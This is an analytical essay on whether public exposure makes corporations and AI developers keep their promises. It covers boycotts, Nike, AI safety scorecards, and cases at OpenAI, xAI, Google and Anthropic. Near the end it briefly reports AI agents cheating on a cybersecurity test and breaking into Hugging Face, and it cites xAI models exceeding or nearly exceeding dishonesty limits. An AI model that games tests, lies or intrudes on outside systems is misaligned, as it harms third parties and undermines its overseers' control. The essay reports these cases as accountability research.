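In *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008), Brayden King studied boycotts of American corporations that newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. Companies were more likely to concede when a boycott got a lot of media attention, especially if their reputation was already declining. King's data leave out the many boycotts that newspapers didn't report, so the success rate among all boycotts must be lower.

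A company can also respond to a boycott without conceding. In *Keeping Up Appearances* (2013), Mary-Hunter McDonnell and King examined 221 boycotts announced in the same period and counted the companies' prosocial claims, meaning public statements about their good works and values. Companies made more of these claims after a boycott began, particularly when the boycott was prominent, when they had a good reputation to protect and when they had often made such claims before. The claims did not have to concern the issue behind the boycott. A company boycotted over pollution might announce a gift to schools, which would add something favorable to its news coverage.

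Brunsson's theory predicts this sort of reply, which leaves the company with more promises to keep.

A longer study by McDonnell, King and Sarah Soule, *A Dynamic Process Model of Private Politics* (2015), reached a more hopeful conclusion. It followed 300 large companies from 1993 to 2009. Those that activists targeted repeatedly tended to adopt defensive measures, such as a board committee on social responsibility or a regular public report. Companies with these measures later became more receptive to activists, which the researchers judged by how they handled shareholders' proposals on social issues. A committee created to calm critics needs members and information, and it gives somebody in the company the job of taking complaints seriously. The budget officials in Tilcsik's government agency had a similar effect.

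The two studies are compatible, because a company may respond to a boycott with words in the first months and still become more open to activists some years later. But a receptive company has only agreed to listen or negotiate, and it may leave its factories as they were. Likewise, an AI developer that responds to criticism with a new safety committee may or may not change its conduct.

### Nike and its suppliers

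The campaign against Nike shows more about conduct, because researchers eventually measured wages and working conditions in the factories. In the early 1990s the labour activist Jeff Ballinger publicised the low pay of Indonesian workers who made Nike's shoes. The company replied that the factories belonged to independent contractors. In 1992 it adopted a code of conduct for them, which critics could then quote. Reporters found children sewing Nike footballs in Pakistan. In 1997 activists released a leaked audit that Nike had commissioned, which described workers in a Vietnamese factory breathing dangerous levels of a toxic solvent.

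With sales falling, Nike's head, Phil Knight, conceded in May 1998 that its product had become "synonymous with slave wages, forced overtime and arbitrary abuse". He promised to raise the minimum age for workers, apply American air-quality standards in shoe factories and include outside organisations in monitoring. In 2005 Nike published the names and addresses of more than 700 contract factories so that outsiders could investigate them.

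Nike moved from denial through tactical concessions to accepting the norm, roughly as the spiral model describes. It is less clear whether it reached the last stage, consistent compliance. *Does Monitoring Improve Labor Standards?* (Locke, Qin and Brause 2007) used Nike's own audits of over 800 suppliers in 51 countries between 1998 and 2005. Conditions improved somewhat at some suppliers, but at many they stayed the same or got worse. By then Nike was making a substantial effort to enforce its code, so the poor results had more to do with the limits of inspection than with pretence. A factory owner who gets a rushed order at a low price still has reason to demand overtime, even if it breaks the code.

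Wages responded better to anti-sweatshop campaigns. In *Multinationals and Anti-Sweatshop Activism* (2010), Ann Harrison and Jason Scorse compared wage growth in Indonesian factories exposed to the campaigns with growth in others, before and after the campaigns began. Real wages rose considerably more in the targeted factories. Profits and investment fell and some smaller plants were more likely to close, but Harrison and Scorse found no significant loss of jobs overall. Because the study had a comparison group, it is some of the best evidence that exposing companies changed what they did. It also suggests that pressure worked best on things that buyers and contractors could change quickly and outsiders could measure.

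Marc Kasky, an activist in California, sued Nike in 1998, claiming that its public defence of its labour record was false advertising. Nike settled in 2003 for $1.5 million, and for a time it held back its report on corporate responsibility. Holding companies to what they say can lead them to say less, which leaves campaigners with less to quote.

### When shaming backfires

Some scholars think that shaming often does harm. Jack Snyder (2020), in *Backlash Against Naming and Shaming*, argues that people who feel condemned by outsiders may respond with anger and resentment instead of shame, particularly if the criticism concerns a practice tied to their identity. Politicians can then present the abuse as a matter of national pride and local reformers as foreign agents. Abacha tried this when he told Nigerians that his critics were tools of foreign propaganda.

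In *The Geopolitics of Shaming* (2023), Rochelle Terman argues that the effect of shaming depends on the relationship between the governments involved. Governments readily condemn their rivals, because they have little to lose and may please voters at home, but the rivals tend to see the criticism as an attack and defy it. Criticism from a friend is more persuasive because the target values the friendship, but friends are reluctant to criticize for the same reason. In an earlier study of the UN's Universal Periodic Review, in which states assess each other's human rights records, Terman and Erik Voeten found that governments were gentler with their strategic partners but more likely to accept a partner's recommendations.

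Defenders of shaming reply that, because of the selection problem, abuses may rise after criticism without rising because of it. Anton Strezhnev, Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons (2021) make a related point in *Testing for Negative Spillovers* about the claim that governments under pressure improve their record on one right but violate another to compensate. A fall in one abuse and a rise in another does not prove that the government traded them off, because the same pressure or crisis could have affected each separately. They re-examined two published findings of this kind and found weaker evidence than the original researchers had reported.

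Others note that victims often ask for the publicity. Orlov's group sent its reports abroad, knowing the risk, because its members saw no other way to influence their government. Quoting a government's own promise also weakens the complaint about foreign values, because the government accepted the standard itself. The resentment Snyder describes remains, but it is harder for officials to justify in public.

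Companies have no direct equivalent of national pride, though employees may unite in defense of their company when they think critics are ignorant or hostile. Terman's argument applies more easily. An AI developer can dismiss a competitor's criticism as self-serving and a long-standing opponent's as predictable. The same criticism would be harder to dismiss from a major customer or a respected former employee, who usually has more to lose by speaking.

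### Conditions that recur

In both literatures, pressure works only if the target needs something from people who care about the broken promise. Risse and Börzel call this social vulnerability and distinguish it from material vulnerability, which depends on economic or military strength. For companies with famous brands, the two are linked. Consumer boycotts over rights violations in Nigeria cost Shell serious revenue, although few boycotts could bankrupt an oil company. Risse and Börzel also warn that some targets can win the argument. After the attacks of September 2001, the US government persuaded many people for a time that the ban on torture should not apply everywhere. Anthropic's argument about less careful rivals is a comparable defence, and customers and legislators who find it convincing will put less pressure on the company.

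The target must also control the conduct in question. A central government can usually stop its army from torturing people more easily than it can stop local police forces, and a long supply chain makes it harder for a company to enforce its labour standards. AI developers have more control than Nike had, since they train and release their models themselves. A developer that breaks a promise to run a test before release therefore can't easily blame anyone else. Criticism helps less if the developer has promised a safeguard that nobody knows how to build.

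Murdie and Davis found that campaigns aimed at states succeeded more often when several kinds of people applied pressure at once. Shareholders, customers and staff can do the same to companies, provided that insiders have the information and outsiders have the influence. Returning to the question on fixed dates also helps. The Helsinki follow-up meetings gave dissidents an occasion to prepare for, and regular factory audits did something similar for Nike's critics. Each major model release could give critics of AI developers a similar occasion.

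The easier change nearly always came first, whether it was a local election, a charitable announcement or a code of conduct. Sometimes a harder one followed, but only after people had spent years refusing to accept the first as enough. By 1993, the Nike campaign had led to a new code of conduct and very little else.

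## Scorecards of AI developers' compliance

Nike's critics could return to the subject whenever somebody audited a factory. Watchdogs and academics have tried to give critics of AI developers similar opportunities by grading the developers, either on the promises they have made or on a standard the graders chose. A journalist can report a grade in one sentence, and a low grade can embarrass a company that nobody has caught in a breach. But graders must first decide what a vague promise requires and what counts as evidence, and these decisions can affect a score as much as the company's conduct does.

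### From a promise to a score

Wang and colleagues turned the White House commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no questions by picking out the separate actions that each commitment mentions, which gave two to seven questions per commitment. They looked for answers in documents that the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024, and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis.

One commitment, to protect unreleased model weights, includes running a "robust insider threat detection program", which would catch an employee trying to steal them. The researchers checked whether each company had publicly shown that it ran such a programme for its models. Anthropic got the point because its Responsible Scaling Policy mentions one. OpenAI got a zero because the researchers found no public evidence. Nvidia and Salesforce offer insider threat detection to their clients, but they also got zeros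 because neither had clearly said that it used such a programme to protect its own AI systems.

OpenAI may well have been watching for thieves without announcing it. But the scoring could also be generous, because the researchers gave credit for constructive steps even when a company was also doing something that worked against the same goal. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Meta defends encryption as a way to protect its users' privacy.

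Two of the researchers scored every company separately, and the whole team then settled their disagreements. The two had agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, or 75.6%. Just over half of the final answers were yes, and two people guessing in that proportion would agree about half the time, so the researchers' result was roughly midway between chance and perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the ambiguous wording of the commitments, which suggests that a company could honestly score itself quite differently.

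### Who scored well on the White House commitments

The companies scored 53.3% on average, although the published paper's abstract gives 54%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 points out of 30, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple came last with 13.3%, but it had signed only in July 2024, so it had less than six months to publish anything that would count.

Wang and colleagues report two different average scores for companies' promise to secure model weights because they score Palantir in two ways. Palantir is a software company that, as far as the researchers know, does not build frontier models. If it gets a zero, the average is 17% and 11 companies have a zero. If it gets full marks because the promise doesn't apply to it, the average is 22.9% and ten companies have a zero. Either treatment is defensible, but the choice for this one company changes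 the average by about six points.

The same problem inflates the highest average score, 92.2% for marking AI-generated sound and pictures so that people can identify them. Many companies earned their points by not making models that generate sound or pictures. Anthropic got four of its 24 points this way. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 83.9%, still higher than the average for any other commitment.

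The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 44.6% for the eight that signed that September. Wang and colleagues suggest that the early signatories' practices already fit the commitments better. The early signatories also had slightly longer to publish documents, but this probably made less difference, since both groups had at least 15 months.

But six of the seven early signatories also belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced AI. The seventh, Inflection, scored 36.7%, below the average for the later group. The gap therefore looks more like a difference between the largest developers and everyone else than an effect of signing early. Forum membership also earned points directly, because the researchers accepted it as evidence that a company shares information about risks. This added at most two points out of 30, or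 about 7 percentage points, while members outscored non-members by almost 34 percentage points.

The researchers scored the companies only once, so they could not show whether signing had changed anything. A company that scored 80% might have done the same things without making a promise. The researchers recommend that, within months of signing, companies report what they have done about each commitment, partly so that outsiders can tell what the commitment added.

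### The Seoul tracker

The Seoul commitments of 2024 were easier to check in one respect, because they came with a deadline. According to the text reproduced in *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, the signatories would publish their safety frameworks by the next summit, which opened in France on 10 February 2025. Nine days later The Midas Project (2025) announced grades for all 16 original signatories. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F. Ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment, including Meta, xAI and Mistral. The watchdog thought that even the companies with frameworks had set vague and incomplete risk thresholds.

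In March 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed frameworks from ten of the 16 companies, although xAI's was still a draft. The other six had therefore not published one. If all six are among the ten companies that fell short, the other four that fell short published frameworks that left out something they had promised. A tracker that recorded only whether a framework existed would have counted all four as compliant.

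The tracker presented its grades as one opinionated view and was meant to be updated as companies released or changed their policies. The grades from February 2025 are a poor guide to the companies' current policies. For example, xAI has since replaced its draft with a full framework and revised that framework twice, so its grade applies to a document no longer in force.

### Nine developers in July 2026

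The broadest scorecard, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), covers more than developers' promises. The Institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Seven outside experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. The experts saw evidence collected up to 3 June and could weight each indicator as they liked. The Institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the area grades.

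Anthropic came first with a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C in the scorecard, although the accompanying text lists OpenAI's grade as a C+. Reviewers gave the lowest grades for existential safety, meaning plans for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. No developer scored above a D+ in that category, and six of the nine got an F.

The reviewers also reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Anthropic argues that if one developer paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace.

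This retreat hardly affected the overall grade. Anthropic scored 2.64 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published the summer before, and 2.66 in 2026, on a scale where an A is worth 4. It still had the best grade for its safety framework, a B-. The reviewers graded the quality of each company's practices and documents, not whether the company had kept its word, so a detailed framework could earn a decent grade even after losing its most demanding promise.

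### Movement between editions

The Institute has published four editions. The table compares three of them for the seven developers that appear in all three. The Chinese company Z.ai was called Zhipu AI in the earliest of the three.

| Developer | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.64) | C+ | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C (2.10) | C+ | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C- (1.76) | C | C (2.01) |
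| Meta | D (1.06) | D | D+ (1.32) |
| xAI | D (1.23) | D | F (0.65) |
| Z.ai | F (0.62) | D | D- (0.88) |
| DeepSeek | F (0.37) | D | F (0.47) |

Over the whole year, the average for these seven companies rose slightly, from 1.40 to 1.47, but four of them dropped to a lower grade between winter and the following summer.

Some of these changes could be due to the revised method. Between winter and summer, the Future of Life Institute kept 35 indicators, added two and brought in one new reviewer. The new indicators, on the military use of AI and on how companies handle serious incidents, are both in the current harms area, which makes up a sixth of the overall score. If they lowered a company's grade in that area by a whole letter, its overall score would fall by 0.17.

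That would be more than enough to explain OpenAI's drop from C+ to C. A C+ starts at 2.3 and OpenAI scored 2.28, so it may have lost as little as 0.02. Its score was also higher than a year earlier, so it is hard to say that its practices got worse.

xAI's fall is harder to explain away. A D requires at least 1.0, so xAI lost at least 0.35 in six months, and the new indicators could account for that only if they had cost it more than two whole letters in current harms. But xAI also failed to complete the Institute's survey, which it had always done before. This left the reviewers with less information about it, and taking part is itself one of the 37 indicators. Some of its fall may therefore reflect what it told the graders rather than what it did.

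DeepSeek's grade went from an F to a D and back within a year, and Z.ai's moved similarly. Companies rarely transform their safety practices and then reverse the changes that quickly, so the grading method probably explains more of the movement than the companies' conduct does.

Meta's improvement is more persuasive because the reviewers could point to specific changes. Meta had run more tests, published a more detailed framework and taken the risks of advanced AI more seriously after a change of leadership. But it published the framework as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe, so the grade alone doesn't show why Meta acted.

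### Does a low score lead to better conduct?

Max Tegmark, who chairs the Institute, says in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that the survey is "already having an impact in internal discussions". As evidence, he points out that more than half of the companies now answer it, after little interest at first. Five of the nine did so in 2026. This is some evidence that companies care about their grades, but filling in a survey takes much less effort than changing a safeguard and can raise a grade directly. Tegmark also has an interest in believing that his survey works. A company's own account of changing a decision because of its grade would be more convincing.

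The disclosure of whistleblowing policies may be a real response to the scorecards. Reports on the summer 2025 edition say that OpenAI was then the only company to have published its policy. By July 2026 Anthropic had published one too, while Google DeepMind and Meta had disclosed some details of theirs. Anthropic may have acted because of its grade, but campaigners were also asking for these policies, and a California law protecting AI whistleblowers took effect in January 2026. Even so, the reviewers judged that the whistleblowing records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match their policies.

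The best evidence that scoring changes how AI developers behave comes from a scorecard on transparency. In October 2023, researchers at Stanford and elsewhere scored ten developers on 100 questions about how they build their models and what happens when people use them, and the average was 37 out of 100. Six months later, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) scored 14 developers on the same questions, and the average was 58.

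Part of this rise came from a change of method, since the researchers searched for the answers themselves in the first round but had developers submit reports in the second. But each developer also disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 questions. The scoring process drew out these disclosures, so there is little doubt that it caused this part of the rise.

In the 2025 edition, the average fell to 40. The researchers had changed some of the questions and added secretive companies such as xAI, so the fall exaggerates any change at the companies they had scored before. Still, they concluded that transparency had deteriorated. Developers had apparently been willing to answer questions for a scorecard without becoming consistently open.

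Evidence that ratings change conduct, rather than just disclosure, has to come from other industries. In *How Firms Respond to Being Rated*, Chatterji and Toffel (2010) studied several hundred companies that received environmental ratings from an agency advising socially responsible investors. Many were rated for the first time, without having asked, because the agency had expanded its coverage. Companies that received poor ratings later cut their toxic emissions more than other companies did. The effect was concentrated in highly regulated industries and among companies that could improve cheaply.

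This is encouraging, but those companies faced pressures that AI developers may not. Investors used the ratings to decide which shares to avoid, and American law already required factories to report their toxic emissions, so companies could not choose what the researchers saw. An AI developer has much more control over the evidence, and a D for safety will matter to it only if customers, investors, staff or legislators act on the grade. The findings also suggest that developers will make changes that sacrifice little revenue, such as publishing a whistleblowing policy, before they agree to delay a profitable model.

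A higher score may not mean that the public is safer, either. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display their hygiene grades. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that inspection scores rose and that fewer people went to hospital with food poisoning. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) re-examined the hospital data, attributed the fall in hospital cases to the end of an earlier salmonella outbreak in southern California, and found no good evidence that the grades had reduced illness.

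It will be much harder to show that a better grade prevented an AI catastrophe than that clean kitchens prevented food poisoning, which researchers have disputed for 16 years. A developer that wants a better grade will also do whatever the graders count. This makes Bromley and Powell's second kind of decoupling, in which an organisation follows a policy that does little to achieve its purpose, a particular danger for scorecards.

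Scorecards can also influence companies indirectly, by giving other people information to use. Kogen, cited by Wang and colleagues, studied an index that grades technology and telecommunications companies on users' rights. She reviewed internal documents from the organisation behind the index, interviewed representatives of 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, and found that the index gave social movements clear, newsworthy information that they could use in different ways. AI grades are newsworthy too. Kulp (2025), in *It's 'kind of jarring'*, compared the winter index to a report card that no company would want to stick on the fridge. If journalists and campaigners keep quoting a grade, it could contribute to the kind of entrapment that Haack and his co-authors described among banks, but only if the company cares what they think.

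### Silence, small promises and partisan graders

Most of these scores depend on what companies choose to reveal. Wang and colleagues gave secretive companies a zero for protecting model weights, while the Future of Life Institute left the subject out because companies disclose so little about it. Leaving it out avoids penalising companies for silence, but it also means that terrible security doesn't lower a developer's score.

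The Institute also concedes that it cannot verify what companies tell it and has to assume that official reports are true, so a dishonest company could get a better grade than an honest one. Candour can also expose a company to criticism. OpenAI was the only developer to explain how its outside testing related to its internal use of a model, and it admitted that the testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. The Institute now recommends that OpenAI evaluate the model's risks earlier. The advice is sensible, but the Institute could not have given it to rivals that had revealed nothing about their testing.

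A developer can avoid a bad compliance score by promising very little. xAI has no score for keeping the White House commitments because it did not sign them, while Apple signed and came last. The Institute's index handles this better because it also grades companies on things they never promised to do. Mistral, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have no safety framework, and none scored above a D- in that area.

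Graders who go beyond a company's own promises have to choose the standard themselves, and people may reasonably disagree with it. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises developers of open models, which anyone can download and adapt. It argued that its customers can add the safety controls they need, and that outside scrutiny of open models is a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe for everyone.

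Axios also pointed out that the Institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. One of them, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be controlled. The Institute organised the statement, so a company can lose credit for not supporting the Institute's own campaign.

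This doesn't make the grades wrong, since Stuart Russell and the other academics on the panel know the subject well, and people indifferent to the risks would be unlikely to spend their time grading companies on them. But it gives a company with a bad grade the easy reply that its critics would have failed it whatever it did. That reply is less convincing when the grade concerns the company's own promise and the grader publishes the evidence behind each point, as Wang and colleagues did for all 480 points.

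## Case histories of AI developers whose gaps were exposed

A scorecard grades a company on a particular date. Learning what exposure led to requires tracing a promise from its wording, through the criticism, to what the company did next. Between 2023 and December 2026, OpenAI, xAI, Google and Anthropic each made at least one promise that outsiders could trace this way, and most made several.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

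OpenAI's 2018 charter said that its primary duty was to humanity, and in 2023 the company joined the White House commitment to empower trust and safety teams. It had never published a promise about what its former employees could say, but neither statement fits well with what Kelsey Piper reported in Vox in May 2024. People leaving OpenAI had to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. If they refused, they could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had refused to sign, said he had expected to give up most of his family's wealth.

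OpenAI replied that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat. Vox then published company documents that contained it, including some with his signature. Within a week of the first article, OpenAI told former employees that they could keep their equity and released most of them from the ban on criticism.

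This change seems to have lasted. Whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that July about other restrictions in OpenAI's contracts, but OpenAI later published its whistleblowing policy.

Naming and shaming rarely happens under conditions as favorable as those in OpenAI's case. A reporter had the documents, and the company had threatened researchers whose colleagues it needed to keep. OpenAI could fix the problem by sending a letter, and it gave up very little by reforming.

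### A fifth of OpenAI's computers

Another OpenAI promise would have cost far more to keep. In July 2023 the company set up a team to work out how people could control AI systems much cleverer than themselves, and said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over the next four years. The words "to date" fixed the amount in 2023, though many people remember the promise as a fifth of all OpenAI's computing power. If the company's computing power then grew tenfold, the promised amount would be only 2% of the total.

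Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and said publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team the same month. *Fortune* then reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power and had never come close to providing the promised 20%.

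That summer, in reply to questions from US senators, OpenAI said that it still upheld the pledge and that the pledge had always covered safety work across the company rather than one team. This reinterpreted the pledge, because the 2023 announcement had named a specific problem, the alignment of superintelligence. Under the broader reading, OpenAI could count computing power it would need anyway, such as what it uses to stop a chatbot from giving dangerous advice.

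OpenAI's answer gave no figures. The four years run until July 2027, so it could still keep even the narrower promise, but outsiders could not tell without seeing its accounts. The press exposed both gaps in the same month, and OpenAI reformed only the one that took few resources to close and was easy to check.

### xAI's late framework and its limit on lying

At the Seoul summit, xAI promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025. It published a draft that month, but Gallagher says the draft was mostly placeholders. The Midas Project and other critics pointed this out. xAI published a fuller version in August, six months late. Criticism may have sped up the work, though xAI presumably already intended to finish the draft.

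xAI's new framework included the limit on lying that its coding model exceeded a week later. xAI argued in its defence that few people would use a coding tool as a general assistant. Gallagher answers that the danger of losing control of a model is arguably greater when the model works on its own, as coding agents do.

xAI's next test was Grok 4.1 Thinking, a general model that it released in November 2025. Gallagher gives its "honesty rate" as 49%, just below the threshold. But the threshold limits lying, so an honesty rate of 49% could mean that the model was over it. xAI's model card lists 0.49 as the rate of dishonesty, which makes sense of her remark and means that the model passed.

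Grok 4.1 passed by one percentage point. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance would typically move a score near 50% by about 1.6 points, so xAI could not be confident that the model lied less than half the time. The result also doesn't show that xAI had improved anything since August, because Grok 4.1 was a different kind of model from the one that had failed. xAI removed the limit from its framework in June 2026.

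### Google's Deep Think

In its Frontier Safety Framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 Google upgraded Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model reasons for longer. The upgraded Deep Think scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, while Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%.

The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. According to Gallagher, a spokesperson first replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model applied. Google gave its assurance about additional safety evaluations only when the group asked again. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro all along, and that people had used a frontier model for seven days before Google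 announced it.

If she is right, Google's first answer was wrong. But even if Google was right about the underlying model, its answer doesn't settle the matter, because the framework refers to an increase in performance, not to a new model. A model that reasons for longer might become better at dangerous tasks as well as puzzles. Google's second answer is a better defence, because the framework requires Google to evaluate the upgrade and Google says it did.

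Gallagher reports no change in Google's procedure. The model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the public some of the missing information, but Google publishes such cards with its major models and had probably planned this one before anybody complained. It was also hard to make people angry about the case, because nobody could point to any harm, and understanding the complaint requires knowing what a reasoning mode is and why a puzzle score might matter for safety.

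### Anthropic gives up its pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy linked a model's capabilities to a set of safeguards called an AI Safety Level. Level 3, for example, applies to models that might help people of modest skill and resources make chemical or biological weapons. In the 2023 version, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if a model reached the next capability threshold before the safeguards were ready.

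Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) always let the company loosen its restrictions under some conditions. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research centre GovAI, Williams and Freund trace how those conditions changed. At first Anthropic could loosen the restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, it was enough that another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

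The company had adjusted smaller promises before. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had not followed the letter of its policy in a few cases. For instance, it had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and its evaluations had omitted some standard techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged the risk minimal. It improved its compliance tracking but also extended the deadline to six months. In May 2025, the month it first applied Level 3 safeguards, it changed a footnote so that the security standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model.

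On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published version 3.0 of its safety policy, which dropped the pledge to pause. Amodei and the board had approved the change unanimously, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, a summary of a report in *TIME*. Anthropic revealed this gap itself and explained it at length. No outsider had caught it releasing a model that the old policy forbade, but it may have been close to building one. Two weeks earlier it had said that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross the next threshold for automating AI research, but that this was getting harder to rule out with confidence.

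Anthropic used to promise to keep risk below a ceiling, which required it to stop there however profitable or useful the model was. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the aim is instead that "the benefits of our models exceed their costs", so the company can accept more risk if it expects more benefit.

### Why Anthropic says it changed course

In a *TIME* interview quoted by Futurism, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone" and that one-sided commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In Version 3.0, Anthropic makes the same argument about less careful rivals. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* notes that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

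In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that the thresholds had turned out to be blurred. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but its results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models are already available by the time such a trial ends. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but an unclear threshold is poor evidence for persuading a government. Some of the later safeguards might also have been impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cites a RAND report which found that protecting a model against the most capable states is "currently not possible".

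Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, expects it to be easier to be honest about risk when finding dangerous capabilities does not require a pause. According to Gallagher, Karnofsky felt enormous pressure inside the company to find that its models lacked those capabilities, because finding otherwise would have meant a ruinous slowdown. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements as a result, but it is hard for an evaluator to judge ambiguous evidence neutrally when one answer would stop the company.

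His argument is also a reason not to leave such judgements to the company. If the threat of a pause can bias its assessment of a model, the prospect of a large contract might too, and version 3.0 removes only the threat of a pause. A company could instead have kept the pledge and let an outsider make the judgement.

The researchers Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted the outcome in July 2024, when they wrote, in a passage that Gallagher quotes, that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". They argued that training a frontier model costs so much that a developer depends on investors and suppliers of computing power, who won't tolerate safety commitments that cut into their returns. Even a company with sincere founders would therefore have to behave much like any other.

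The prediction that Anthropic would drop the pledge before it ever forced a pause was correct. The explanation behind the prediction is harder to confirm. Kaplan's remarks fit it fairly well, but there is no public evidence that investors demanded the change, and a charity would have had the same difficulty interpreting its own tests.

### The reply from critics and defenders

Most critics who knew the policy well did not ask Anthropic to keep it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz thanks the company for admitting in advance that it would not keep its word, which he prefers to a silent breach later. He still thinks that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on and should lose trust for it. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, as saying that the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people who break promises should be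 held accountable.

Their main evidence is how Anthropic's staff used to talk about the policy. When somebody complained online that it didn't say when the company would pause, Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher there, answered that the conditions were "very clear" and accused critics of not having read it. Habryka says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Hubinger maintains that he was only describing where the lines were, not promising that nobody would move them. Mowshowitz finds this unconvincing and points out that Anthropic had benefited from the impression that the policy was binding. He also recalls that people once believed Anthropic would not push forward the frontier of AI capabilities, and says the company did nothing to correct them.

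Anthropic's escape clause was public, but few people read it, and the company gained a reputation for having made a binding commitment. This resembles the false signalling that Jordan and colleagues found people resent in hypocrites.

The critics drew different conclusions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for more than two decades, said he had never given the policy any credence and asked readers to notice how often his cynicism ends up right. He also warned them not to count hopeful signs against it too early. Mowshowitz was sceptical rather than cynical, writing that he would publicly say he had been wrong if Anthropic later made a long and costly pause.

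Williams and Freund, by contrast, disliked the revision at first but came to favour it on balance. In their view, Anthropic could have kept the pledge and fallen behind when it had to pause, kept it and then invoked the escape clause, or dropped it openly. The escape clause would have given the company an incentive to argue that its models added little danger, even when they added a lot. They also stress that none of the existing safeguards got weaker, and that Anthropic now promises a serious effort to match any rival's better safeguard if the cost is similar. But they worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without offering anything in return. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers had found weaker pause pledges at other developers by July, which is consistent with this worry but doesn't show that anyone was copying Anthropic.

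The commitments that replaced the pledge have had some effect. In April, Anthropic reported that it had met two goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which were merely to launch some research projects and to write an internal report. A third, more demanding goal was an automated method that would find at least as many ways around its biological and chemical safeguards as all the outsiders it pays for finding them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met this goal on 6 October 2026, nearly three months early, by its own assessment. Also in April, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, gained the power to ask for outside review of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. Anthropic seems able to keep promises of this kind, but none of them obliges it to stop.

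### OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face

The most serious incident of 2026 did not clearly break a specific commitment. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. OpenAI was still using the agents only internally. Under its Preparedness Framework, highly capable models needed safeguards before release, but only models at the Critical level needed them during development. OpenAI may therefore have followed its framework as written and still failed to contain its own agents, which is the sort of gap between means and ends that Bromley and Powell describe.

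Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Four days later OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible, and said so. In August it published a technical report, and two safety nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, published their own investigation. Campaigners usually meet denial and excuses first, but OpenAI offered little of either, perhaps because Hugging Face had its own records and was going to investigate anyway.

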